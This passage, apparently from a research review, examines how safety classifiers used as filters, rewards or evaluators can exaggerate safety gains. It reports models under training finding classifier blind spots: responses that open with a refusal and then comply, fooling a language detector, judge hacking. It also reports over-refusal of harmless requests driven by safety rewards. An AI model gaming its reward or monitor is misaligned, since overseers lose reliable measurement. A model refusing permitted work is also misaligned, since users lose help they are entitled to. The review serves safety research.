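Image generation provides the best controlled test of whether scoring with the filter's own classifier exaggerates the benefit of filtering. *No Safe Dose* trained the same image generator repeatedly, varying the share of unsafe images in the data. LlavaGuard classified the training images as safe or unsafe and also provided the main scores for the finished models. Three other classifiers then rescored the outputs.

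Each model generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. LlavaGuard flagged 16.6% of the images when it had found no unsafe images in the training data. The rate was 20.6% when unsafe images made up 1.2% of the data, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. With ordinary prompts, the rate stayed around 1% regardless of the training data.

The other classifiers measured different levels of unsafe output than LlavaGuard did, but the direction of change was the same. The last column shows how much each rate falls when the 1.2% is removed.

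| Classifier | With 1.2% unsafe images | With none | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 20.6% | 16.6% | 19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 11.0% | 9.2% | 16% |
| ShieldGemma | 22.9% | 19.3% | 16% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 12.0% | 9.2% | 23% |

The fall LlavaGuard measured lies between those measured by the other classifiers, whereas the training classifier in the example of 1,000 responses measured the largest fall. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other text encoders, which convert the prompt into numbers for the image generator. Both times, at least one outside classifier measured a larger relative fall than LlavaGuard. Reusing LlavaGuard therefore does not seem to have inflated the benefit. The filter removed only 1.2% of the images, so LlavaGuard's errors had little chance to affect the model.

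The choice of classifier mattered much more for the estimated level of unsafe output, which ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% for the same model. The study reports no human labels for the generated images, so its results don't show which classifier's estimate is closest to the true rate.

LlavaGuard may have left unsafe images in the training data, which could explain the remaining 16.6%. To test this, the researchers removed every image that any of the four classifiers flagged. This took out another 14.7% of the data, mostly because of Llama Guard 3. After retraining, LlavaGuard, which was also one of the four filters, still classified 13.6% of the output as unsafe.

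The three-point drop is about what we would expect if LlavaGuard had missed some unsafe images. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged 1.0% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed. Since adding 1.2% unsafe images raised the output rate by four points, removing another 1.0% could plausibly lower it by about three.

But the drop could also be due to chance. The researchers trained five versions of the model on data without flagged images, changing only the random starting point, and generated five sets of images from each. The rates ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, so 13.6% is well within the range for the ordinary filter. The same check supports the main result, because the rate for models trained with 1.2% unsafe images never fell below 20.6%. The exact ranges may be unreliable, because the first row of figures for each dataset in the published table is identical to its first column,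 which looks like a copying error.

*No Safe Dose* attributes most of the remaining unsafe output to the generator combining harmless elements into something unsafe. For example, a model that has learned knives, people and red liquid separately could combine them on request. Two other results fit this explanation. Fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive images that all four classifiers labeled safe raised the rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 25.3%. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to suppress unsafe concepts lowered it to 9.6% without any change to the images. Still, filtering cannot remove an unsafe image that all four classifiers miss, and estimating how many remain would require people to check a sample of the 6.69 million images that passed.

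## Using a safety classifier as the reward

When a safety classifier supplies the reward, its misses can spread during training in a way that they cannot in a filtered corpus.

### From a score to a reward

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. With a safety classifier as the source of the reward, one round works like this:

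1. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt, for example eight.
2. The classifier gives each response a probability of harm, p, which the procedure turns into a reward such as r = 1 − p.
3. The procedure computes each response's advantage, A = (r − μ) / σ, where μ is the mean reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty usually limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.
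5. The adjusted model answers the next prompts, and the cycle repeats.

If a classifier gives a group of four responses to a harmful request probabilities of harm of 0.02, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.98, their advantages are 1.09, 0.91, −0.91 and −1.09. If the second response is harmful and the classifier has missed it, training reinforces it almost as strongly as the harmless first one. If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

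### Why training finds the misses

Filtering the training data once leaves any kind of text that the classifier misses about as common as before. When the classifier supplies the reward, the model learns to write more of whatever scored well, so the kind of text that the classifier misses can appear more often in the next round and be rewarded again.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, measured this spread on sums of decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly. They added specific errors to an accurate answer checker and used it to reward two small language models for 500 steps. With the unaltered checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

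A checker that accepts a wrong answer makes an error similar to that of a safety classifier that misses harmful content. When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned full reward, and the models stopped improving. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

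Random errors did much less damage, slowing training but hardly changing the final result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty checkers, reports the same contrast. It adds that random errors do lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and a penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the models' final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-correct answers that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. The checker then made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate. Their accuracy depended more on how often the model already wrote the kind of response that the checker wrongly accepted, and on whether such responses tended to be correct. Rare patterns that went with wrong answers became less common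 during training. A blind spot in a safety classifier is therefore most dangerous if the model already writes the kind of harmful text that the classifier misses.

A more accurate judge still helps. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tested 12 combinations of judge and model and found that the more accurate judges were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

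When the checker rejected correct answers, the equivalent of a safety classifier's false alarms, it only delayed training. This was true even when it rejected every answer in English, because one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector. A model trained on a safety classifier's verdicts can avoid false alarms more simply by refusing.

### Two outcomes for missed harm

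*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) distinguishes two possible outcomes for the harmful output that a classifier misses, concentration and escape. In concentration, the model produces less harmful output overall, but a larger share of what remains is the kind the classifier misses. In escape, the model produces more of that kind than it did before training.

Two measures are needed to tell whether the model has learned to evade the classifier or only produces less of the harm that the classifier catches. The first is the percentage of harmful responses that the classifier passes, and the second is the percentage of all responses that are harmful and pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, training cut the harmful responses that the classifier catches from 160 to 16 and left the 40 it misses unchanged. The first measure rose from 20% to 71%, while the second stayed at 4%. Anyone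 who looked only at the first would wrongly conclude that the model had learned to evade the classifier.

In theory, a yes-or-no reward should make the amount rise slightly. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the endpoint that training with a reward and a drift penalty approximates:

new probability = original probability × exp(βr) / Z.

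Here r is the reward, β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If every response that passes earns 1 and every other earns 0, harmless responses and misses grow by the same factor. If the 1,000 responses are possible answers to a single prompt and the visible harm disappears entirely, the 800 harmless responses and 40 misses scale up to a total of 1,000, of which about 48 are misses.

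Harmful responses that the classifier misses will become less common only if something distinguishes them from harmless ones. The model may generalise from avoiding the harm that the classifier flags to avoiding similar harm that it misses. The reward may also differ between the two. If the classifier gives a harmless response a 1% probability of harm and a missed harmful one 5%, both pass, but a reward based on those probabilities is still higher for the harmless response.

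### The misses that Jev shares with guard models

Jev, the grading model that Rao and Callison-Burch also tested, is a commercial product from TypeSafe that gives a probability as its answer to a fixed question about a response. Judges like this are cheap to run, so a team can accept their confident verdicts and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger model. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 93% confidence, the lowest level at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples. They use the term "confident miss" for a harmful response that Jev passes with at least 93% confidence, and which therefore isn't sent to the stronger model.

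They first tested Jev on WildGuardTest, a set of human-labeled responses. Of the 267 harmful responses, Jev confidently passed 30, or 11.2%. It never confidently flagged a harmless one. A newer version of Jev did about the same, with 29 confident misses and no confident false alarms. Requiring 99% confidence cut the misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but left 63% of all responses for the stronger model to check.

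When the researchers let each guard model set aside its least certain 19.4% of verdicts, as Jev did, Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 harmful responses and WildGuard missed 33, compared with Jev's 30. Llama Guard 3 shared 15 of Jev's misses and WildGuard shared 16. If the errors were independent, the expected overlaps would be about 3 and 4.

These overlaps correspond to an error correlation of roughly 0.45 with each guard model, by the formula for joint errors. Kohli found a similar correlation, 0.39, among language models judging pairs of sentences, but the items here are harmful responses, which are the relevant items for circular evaluation. A developer who rewarded a model with Jev and then scored it with Llama Guard 3 at these settings would have overlooked half of the harm that Jev had confidently missed.

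### How the reward changed the misses

The researchers then trained two chat models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with seven billion. Each run lasted 300 steps, with eight responses to each of 32 prompts per step. Harmful requests made up 40% of the prompts, borderline ones 30% and general instructions 30%. The six reward conditions differed mainly in how they scored responses to the harmful requests:

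| Condition | Reward for a response to a harmful request | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 minus Jev's probability of harm | Llama, Qwen |
| Probability plus helpfulness | The same, with a helpfulness score added on the other prompts | Llama, Qwen |
| Yes-or-no | 1 if Jev's probability of harm is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | Llama |
| Delegation | Jev's probability where it is confident, GPT-4o mini's verdict elsewhere | Llama, Qwen |
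| Language model verdict | GPT-4o mini's verdict, 1 or 0 | Llama, Qwen |
| WildGuard | 1 minus WildGuard's probability of harm | Llama |

On the borderline and general prompts, every condition also rewarded the model for not refusing.

Two reference judges measured the harm and never contributed to the reward. The main judge, Qwen3Guard, scored every response, and the researchers counted only responses it labeled "unsafe" as harmful. The other was gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI. Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 steps of each run with steps 150 to 299.

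When the reward was Jev's probability, alone or with the helpfulness score, the amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs as measured by Qwen3Guard, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. As measured by gpt-oss, it fell in 10 of the 11. The share of harm that passed rose in 37 of 44 comparisons across runs and ways of counting harm, so the usual outcome was concentration.

With the yes-or-no reward, the amount rose significantly in both runs, which meets the study's criterion for escape. The table shows Llama's results for two runs per reward. The first three numeric columns use Qwen3Guard's labels.

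| Reward | Harmful responses | Share of harm passed | Passed harm, Qwen3Guard | Passed harm, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, run 1 | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 0.70% → 0.44% |
| Probability, run 2 | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 1.12% → 0.72% |
| Yes-or-no, run 1 | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 1.42% → 1.98% |
| Yes-or-no, run 2 | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 1.49% → 2.16% |
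| WildGuard, run 1 | 8.8% → 0.4% | 3.1% → 55.2% | 0.27% → 0.21% | 0.95% → 2.01% |
| WildGuard, run 2 | 10.1% → 0.6% | 1.5% → 33.0% | 0.16% → 0.21% | 1.18% → 1.54% |

A developer who ignored the confident misses would overstate how much harm fell. In the second probability run, the harm that Jev flagged or was unsure about fell by 78%, while the harm that it confidently passed fell by only 25%. Total harm fell by 71%, so the overstatement would be about 7 percentage points. It would be about 1 point in the first probability run, and 11 and 14 points in the two yes-or-no runs. These figures assume that Qwen3Guard's labels are correct.

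A standard benchmark would not have separated the two rewards so clearly. HarmBench measures how often a model carries out harmful requests. The original Llama did so 28.7% of the time. After training with the probability reward, the rate was 4.0% in one run and 15.3% in the other. With the yes-or-no reward, it was 16.3% and 16.7%. A team that looked only at HarmBench would have accepted both rewards. A second benchmark, StrongREJECT, gave some sign of a difference. Lower scores are safer, and the original model scored 0.018. The score fell to 0.009 and 0.013 with the probability reward but rose to 0.021 and 0.022 with the yes-or-no reward.

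The difference most likely comes from how GRPO compares responses. With the yes-or-no reward, all eight responses got the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful requests, so the model learned nothing from those groups. With the probability reward, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups, because even when all eight responses pass, the reward can still be higher for the one that looks least harmful. Lee and colleagues also note that rewards within the remaining groups were far more spread out under the yes-or-no reward, but GRPO removes most of that difference when it divides by the standard deviation.

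The evidence against yes-or-no rewards is limited to one model. With GPT-4o mini's verdicts, which are also yes or no, as the reward, passed harm rose in both Llama runs, though not significantly, and fell in both Qwen runs. Nobody ran the yes-or-no version of Jev on the Qwen model. When the researchers later split the prompts by subject, the rise on Llama was significant only for medical and mental-health requests, and results from gpt-oss did not confirm it there.

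### When WildGuard supplied the reward

Training with WildGuard's probability as the reward almost eliminated the responses that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful, but the rate of harmful responses that WildGuard passed stayed flat. When gpt-oss judged harmfulness instead, that rate rose in both runs, and the increase in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%, was significant.

Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. WildGuard, which supplied the reward, was vulnerable to this pattern even though it has a separate label for refusals. Qwen3Guard came from a different developer, but it labelled only 18 of 310 such responses from late in training as unsafe. If the researchers had used Qwen3Guard as the only evaluator, they would have seen no sign of escape.

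The two judges' estimates differ more in the size of the improvement than in its direction. Dividing the amount of harm that passed by the share of harm that passed gives gpt-oss's estimate of all harmful responses, which fell from about 9.8% to 3.0% in the first run. Qwen3Guard's final figure was 0.4%. The benchmark results were also mixed. HarmBench fell to 4.0% and 6.3% in the two runs, while StrongREJECT ended above its starting level in both. No people labelled these responses, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

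### What people thought of the suspected misses

A reference judge also makes errors, so Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses. These came from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs that used Jev's probability and a stronger drift penalty. Sixty were suspected misses, which Jev had passed with high confidence but Qwen3Guard had marked unsafe or controversial.

The final human label was "harmful" for 8 of the 60 (13.3%, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 23.3%), and for 2 of the 18 that Qwen3Guard had labeled unsafe (11.1%). The reference judge had therefore overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. Based on its labels, roughly 1% of the responses to harmful requests late in these runs were harmful but passed the classifier. The corrected figure would be nearer 0.1%.

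The audit also found that two of the 98 responses that both Jev and Qwen3Guard rated safe were harmful according to the final label. After weighting by how common such responses were in training, this is about 0.1% of a much larger group. Harm that both judges missed could therefore be about as common as the harm that Qwen3Guard correctly flagged, although each estimate rests on two examples.

A stronger judge would not have solved the problem. GPT-4o mini caught none of the 10 responses that Jev had confidently passed but whose final label was harmful, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one.

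The annotators agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.21. They gave the same label to 85% of the 193 responses that both could judge, differing on 29. Kappa is much lower than 85% because it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when most responses are plainly harmless and both annotators rarely choose "harmful".

The two annotators never agreed that a suspected miss was harmful, although one or the other called 20 of the 60 harmful. The researchers settled disagreements by following a designated annotator, so they counted 8 as harmful. If they had followed the other annotator, they would have counted at least 12. Even if all 20 are counted as harmful, two thirds of these Qwen3Guard flags were false alarms.

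The audit measured misses only at the end of training, so it cannot show whether they increased. It also left out the yes-or-no and WildGuard runs, where the signs of escape appeared. The increases in those runs could be real, or they could consist largely of text that people would consider acceptable.

### Unclear harm or a wrong verdict

Lee and colleagues suggest that the classifiers share a blind spot for borderline cases that people also find unclear. If so, many of the shared misses are disputes about what counts as harm, which no evaluator would settle.

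Qwen's work on its guard model supports this reading. When the team doubled the proportion of safe examples in the training data, the model began to pass borderline texts that it had previously flagged. The team used this effect to find controversial examples by training one model on extra safe examples and another on extra unsafe ones, then labeling texts "controversial" where the two models' predictions conflicted. Two developers who happen to choose a similar balance of safe and unsafe examples could end up with classifiers that pass the same borderline texts, even if they share no data.

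Jev seems to be more permissive than the people who labelled WildGuardTest, and the guard models may share some of that leniency. A well-calibrated judge should give a probability near the middle on a truly unclear case, but Jev was at least 93% sure of every one of its 30 misses. The errors also ran in one direction. If Jev and the labellers had split at random over doubtful cases, there should have been some confident false alarms too.

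The responses that open with a refusal and then comply are even harder to dismiss as unclear cases, because reading a response to the end is usually enough to tell whether it supplies what the user asked for.

The shared errors probably include both borderline cases and misreadings. A count of misses on borderline cases means little until the developer has decided on a policy and written it precisely enough for annotators to agree. Misreadings are ordinary errors that people can identify without debating definitions.

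### Safety through refusal

A model can also get a high safety reward without exploiting unsafe text that the classifier misses. Qwen showed this in 2025 when it used the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard to train Qwen3-4B, a language model of similar size. The first reward was 1 if the guard model labelled both the model's reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise, including when it labelled either one as controversial.

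The trained model refused almost everything because the reward gave no credit for being useful. The guard model correctly classified those refusals as safe, so they were not misses.

The second reward mixed in a score H for helpfulness, which came from a separate reward model:

- for unsafe text, the reward was H or −10, whichever was lower;
- for a refusal, it was H or −5, whichever was lower;
- for any other response, it was H.

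The reward therefore ranked a safe and useful answer above a refusal, and a refusal above unsafe text. To guard against inflated scores in the final evaluation, the team replaced Qwen3Guard with WildGuard and Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, which judged responses to a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. The first figure in each cell is for the model's ordinary mode and the second is for its reasoning mode.

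| Training | Safe according to WildGuard | Safe according to Qwen3-235B | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% / 59.0% | 47.5% / 43.8% | 12.9% / 6.5% |
| Guard's verdict only | 100.0% / 100.0% | 99.7% / 99.7% | 96.6% / 95.2% |
| Mixed reward | 98.1% / 97.4% | 86.5% / 83.4% | 5.3% / 6.2% |

Training with the mixed reward raised the model's safety score, as measured by WildGuard, from about 60 to over 97, and the model refused less often than the original. It also did slightly better than the original on a benchmark of open-ended requests. In reasoning mode, its score on a test of science knowledge fell from 55.9 to 51.2.

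In ordinary mode, the model's unsafe responses fell by 95% when scored by WildGuard and by 74% when scored by Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B was the stricter evaluator even though it was more closely related to the reward model, Qwen3Guard, whose training data it had helped label. If circularity were the only factor, we would expect Qwen3-235B to be more lenient. Perhaps it applies a broader definition of harm, or perhaps WildGuard shares more of Qwen3Guard's misses, as it did in the Jev study. We can't tell whether either explanation is right without human labels, but the improvement was large according to both evaluators.

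Refusing harmless requests is a common side effect of safety rewards. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists it as one of the main ways models exploit such rewards when prompts include images. In the Jev study, the probability reward raised the Qwen model's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look dangerous, from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. Adding a helpfulness score made Llama's answers better than the original model's in paired comparisons, but the Qwen model still refused 70.2% and 26.6% of the OR-Bench-Hard requests.

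Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, removed the harm classifier from the reward. They labelled prompts as harmful or harmless in advance and checked each answer against a list of refusal phrases. Refusing a harmful prompt earned a bonus, refusing a harmless one brought an equal penalty, and a helpfulness model rewarded the better answers to harmless prompts. This avoids the problem of harmful responses that a classifier would miss, but it treats refusal as the only good answer to a harmful prompt, whereas Qwen's mixed reward also rewards a safe and useful reply.

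### Several reward models at once

Another defence is to average the scores of several reward models, so that a bad response scores well only if most of them overrate it. Among early experiments, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this most directly. It predates the current guard models, and its reward models were versions of Google's T5 that scored text for quality or factual accuracy, not safety. It remains relevant because the researchers controlled how closely the reward models were related.

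Researchers pretrained T5 five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data.

The differences appeared once a reward model had chosen among many candidate outputs. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that made the choice scored the chosen outputs higher than models from other runs did. They had inherited some of the same errors, and using larger models did not eliminate the difference. In summarisation, the summaries chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five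 from different runs raised it to 90%.

Reinforcement learning moved the model further from its starting point than choosing among candidates did, and it exposed errors that all five reward models shared:

- When trained for helpfulness, the model wrote about half its answers as lists, a format found in about 8% of the human-rated examples.
- When trained for good summaries, it doubled their length.
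- When trained for factual accuracy, it wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

Averaging stopped none of this, because every member of the group liked the same features.

Eisenstein and colleagues also encountered circular evaluation. Their main evaluator was a larger T5 model trained on the same human preferences as the reward models. When they used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences, as an evaluator, they found additional cases, missed by the T5 model, in which further training made the output worse.

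Later work found that a reward model's scores depend on the pretrained model it starts from as well as the random seed. Christian and colleagues fine-tuned reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models. The study covered values rather than safety verdicts, but guard models also start from pretrained language models and could inherit leanings in the same way.

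There is also a clearer account of why averaging stops helping. As a group grows, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows, training with its average score approaches the result of training on whatever bias the members share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a limit for the case where a group of judges picks the best of K candidates. If *v* is the variance of the judges' average error, their score overstates the quality of the chosen response by at most

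√(2*v* ln K)

on average, apart from any constant bias on that prompt. The limit rises slowly with more searching, by a factor of 1.4 between 8 and 64 candidates. As with voting panels, adding judges helps only up to a point. With an error correlation of 0.45, the level that Jev had with the guard models, even an unlimited number of judges would reduce the limit by only a third. The formula assumes that very large errors are rare, and it does not cover a model that keeps changing in response to the judges.

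In a test on mathematics problems, five judges together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did, and their scores were less inflated. The model that wrote the candidate answers solved only 3% of the problems, so the gain may differ elsewhere. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did no better than a plain average at picking correct answers.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates a response by the same amount, the judges still agree, and their scores are identical to those accurate judges would give a better response. Finding such an error takes information from outside the group, such as an exact check of the answer or a person's label.

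## Keeping the evaluator separate from training

A held-out evaluator is a classifier that a developer uses only to measure a model, never to filter its training data, reward it or choose between its versions. It can still make the same errors as the training classifier if the two share a base model or were trained on labels from the same annotators. A developer can separate the two in seven respects, including the construct, which is the explicit definition of what a classifier should measure.

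| What to keep apart | Errors this guards against | Errors this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Quirks of a single training run | Whatever both classifiers learned from the same base model, texts and labels |
| Base model | Gaps and leanings from pretraining | Mistakes in shared labels |
| Training data | False patterns in one collection, such as treating the names of minority groups as toxic | The same pattern in a similar collection |
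| Source of labels | Mistakes by one group of annotators or one labelling model | Mistakes that most annotators or models make |
| Construct | Harm that one definition omits | Misreadings of text that both definitions cover |
| Access during development | Fitting the model to the evaluator through repeated tests | Errors that the evaluator shares with the training classifier anyway |
| Organisation in charge | Picking a flattering evaluator, threshold or version | Technical ties between classifiers from different organisations |

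A classifier trained on another's verdicts can still behave more like an otherwise unrelated classifier that shares its base model. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) gives an example. The company AutoTrust trained an open model, JEV-9B, on answers from the commercial grading model Jev, and reported that the two were almost indistinguishable on questions from the training domains. But on phrases that gave no clue to gender, JEV-9B answered "girl" 94% of the time, while Jev did so 23% of the time. The figure for clef-flash, an otherwise unrelated grading model with the same base as JEV-9B, was 85%. Jev answered "nonbinary" in 66% of cases and JEV-9B never did. A developer who checked only where JEV-9B's labels came from would have missed its closer resemblance to clef-flash.

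### Repairing a pipeline

In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) suggest using different classifiers at different points of a pipeline. Their report came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 AI specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. They point out that a classifier that misses harmful content in a live product will miss it again during development. A developer might therefore run the small Llama Guard 1B in the product, where speed matters, and Google's larger and slower ShieldGemma 27B offline. Their advice concerns filtering, but the same reasoning applies equally to scoring evaluations.

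Take a developer who uses Llama Guard 3 for everything: to remove unsafe examples from the fine-tuning data, reward the model, choose the best of 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and score the result. The developer could repair the evaluation in six steps:

1. Score the model with a guard model from another company, such as NVIDIA's Aegis. This changes the weights and the organisation. But the full name of Aegis contains "LlamaGuard" and it carries the Llama licence, so it probably has a base model from the same family.
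2. Replace Aegis with WildGuard, whose developers released its training data, and search those data for overlap. François and colleagues list released training data for only four of 20 safety filters. Llama Guard 3 is not among the four, so the developer can inspect only one side.
3. Find out who or what labelled the examples. If the same language model labelled data for both classifiers, both may have learned its mistakes.
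4. Write down the policy and compare it with each classifier's categories. Llama Guard 3 has a category for elections, for instance, which WildGuard's list lacks. Prompts on subjects that only one classifier covers need separate results.
5. Choose the checkpoint with Llama Guard 3, and run WildGuard only on the original model and the final one.
6. Give the test prompts and WildGuard's settings to someone outside the training team, who runs the evaluation and reports the result whatever it is.

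In the 1,000-response example, scoring with the training classifier overstated the fall in harm by 18 percentage points. An evaluator with an error correlation of 0.45, about the level between Jev and two guard models, would overstate it by 8 points. The real figure for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could be higher or lower, and the tests of pairs from different families suggest that changing family alone may not help much.

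These repairs improve the measurement, but the model still learns from whatever Llama Guard 3 misses. If the training pipeline followed the Convening's advice, with one classifier for the filter and another for the reward, the second could penalise what the first let through.

### Why choosing a checkpoint counts as training

Using an evaluator to choose a checkpoint doesn't change any weights, but it makes the final model depend on that evaluator. The chosen checkpoint also scores well partly by chance. Suppose that 20 checkpoints are equally safe and that the evaluator would flag 5% of each one's responses in the long run. If the developer tests each on 1,000 responses, the measured rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 will average about 3.7%. If the developer tested the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts, its rate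 would average 5%.

New prompts don't help when the choice of checkpoint rests on the evaluator's systematic misses. Suppose one checkpoint writes 50 harmful responses in 1,000 and the evaluator misses 30 of them, while another writes 40 and the evaluator misses 10. The evaluator counts 20 for the first and 30 for the second. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the lower count gets the more harmful one, and would probably get it again with any similar set of prompts. The same can happen when a developer uses the evaluator to set a hyperparameter, such as the learning rate or the strength of the drift penalty, or goes back to training after a disappointing final score.

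Choosing a checkpoint by the held-out evaluator's scores exerts much weaker pressure than using that evaluator as a reward. Each run in the Jev study rewarded 76,800 responses, whereas picking one of 20 checkpoints is a single decision among models that training has already produced. If all 20 have similar blind spots, the choice does little harm. But the developer can't tell from the evaluator's scores whether they do, so it is safer to choose with another classifier and save the held-out one for the final evaluation.

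### Held-out evaluators in use

Qwen trained a model with rewards from Qwen3Guard and scored it with WildGuard, a held-out evaluator. Image generation has other examples, such as *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), where the training reward comes from software that reads the text in a generated image and three other scorers appear only in the final test. The paper adds a human comparison, but it covers only 30 prompts, and one of the authors made all the judgements.

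*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* uses a held-out judge, a large Qwen model that the researchers call only during evaluation, to mark responses that earn reward without properly answering the request. The researchers then calculate how common these are among the responses that the training reward scored higher than the model's answers from before reinforcement learning. A high rate means that some of the apparent improvement comes from errors in the reward. A developer could test a safety reward the same way, by giving the held-out evaluator the responses whose training scores improved most.

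To save resources, one judge can score the full evaluation while others re-score a sample, as *It's Just a Small Weapon* did for harmfulness and three other measures.

Held-out evaluators can still fail along with the training judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics using a judge that had no reference answers. The judge passed more answers while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other families also accepted the wrong answers. A good benchmark score doesn't settle which classifier to trust either. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its performance during training, and that uncorrelated errors mattered more.

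### Sending disagreements to a person

A developer with two evaluators can have people review the responses on which the evaluators disagree. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and each evaluator misses 10% of the harmful ones and flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.45, they will disagree on about 57 responses, 10 of them harmful. Reviewing those 57 cuts the number of missed harmful responses from 10 to 5. Both evaluators pass the remaining 5, so reviewers can't find them from the scores.

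*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) tested two judges on AI agents that operate computers. One judge reads the record of the agent's actions, and the other inspects the state of the computer afterwards. On a benchmark called OS-Harm, the error rate was 20% when every verdict was accepted, and 15% on the 84% of cases where the judges agreed. Across the study's test sets, the judges alone caught 60% and 78% of the harm. Counting an episode as harmful if either judge reported harm caught 86%.

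On OS-Harm, a single judge given both kinds of evidence caught 69% of the harm, compared with 77% for the two separate judges combined. The judge also made fewer evidence-gathering checks when it had the agent's record, 7.4 per episode instead of 18.5. In one episode, it found the harm when it could only inspect the computer, but reported none when it also had the record. This is a reason to keep evaluators separate from each other as well as from training. There is less room to do this in chatbot evaluations, because both classifiers usually have only the same text to read.

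### A fresh classifier for the finished model

A developer can also build the evaluator after training ends. The model cannot have adapted to that classifier, although it may have adapted to errors that the new classifier shares with the one used in training.

Separating the evaluator from training matters most for classifiers that read a model's internal state, because training changes that state. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues disturbed the numerical representations that such classifiers take as input. A shift of about one degree lowered their AUC from 85% to 50%. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The classifiers were still highly confident in 72% of their wrong verdicts, so a developer who monitored only their confidence could easily have missed the failure.

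Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared probes, which read a model's internal activations, from before and after training. The experiment went as follows:

1. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion parameters and no alignment training replied to toxic comments from Civil Comments. Detoxify labelled each reply toxic or not.
2. Each probe learned to predict these labels from 500 replies, using the average activations in one layer of the model.
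3. For each of 10,000 prompts, the model wrote five replies. Detoxify, one probe or the average of ten probes picked the least and the most toxic.
4. The model trained on most of these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.
5. The researchers tested the training probes again, along with two held-out probes that had played no part in training and two new probes fitted to the finished model.

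The original model gave toxic replies to 23% of the test prompts. The last three columns show AUC on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What picked the replies | Toxic replies after training | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 11% | None used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The probes that guided training still worked well afterwards, so the model had not learned to evade them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserves the features a probe relies on, because the model needs them to tell preferred replies from rejected ones.

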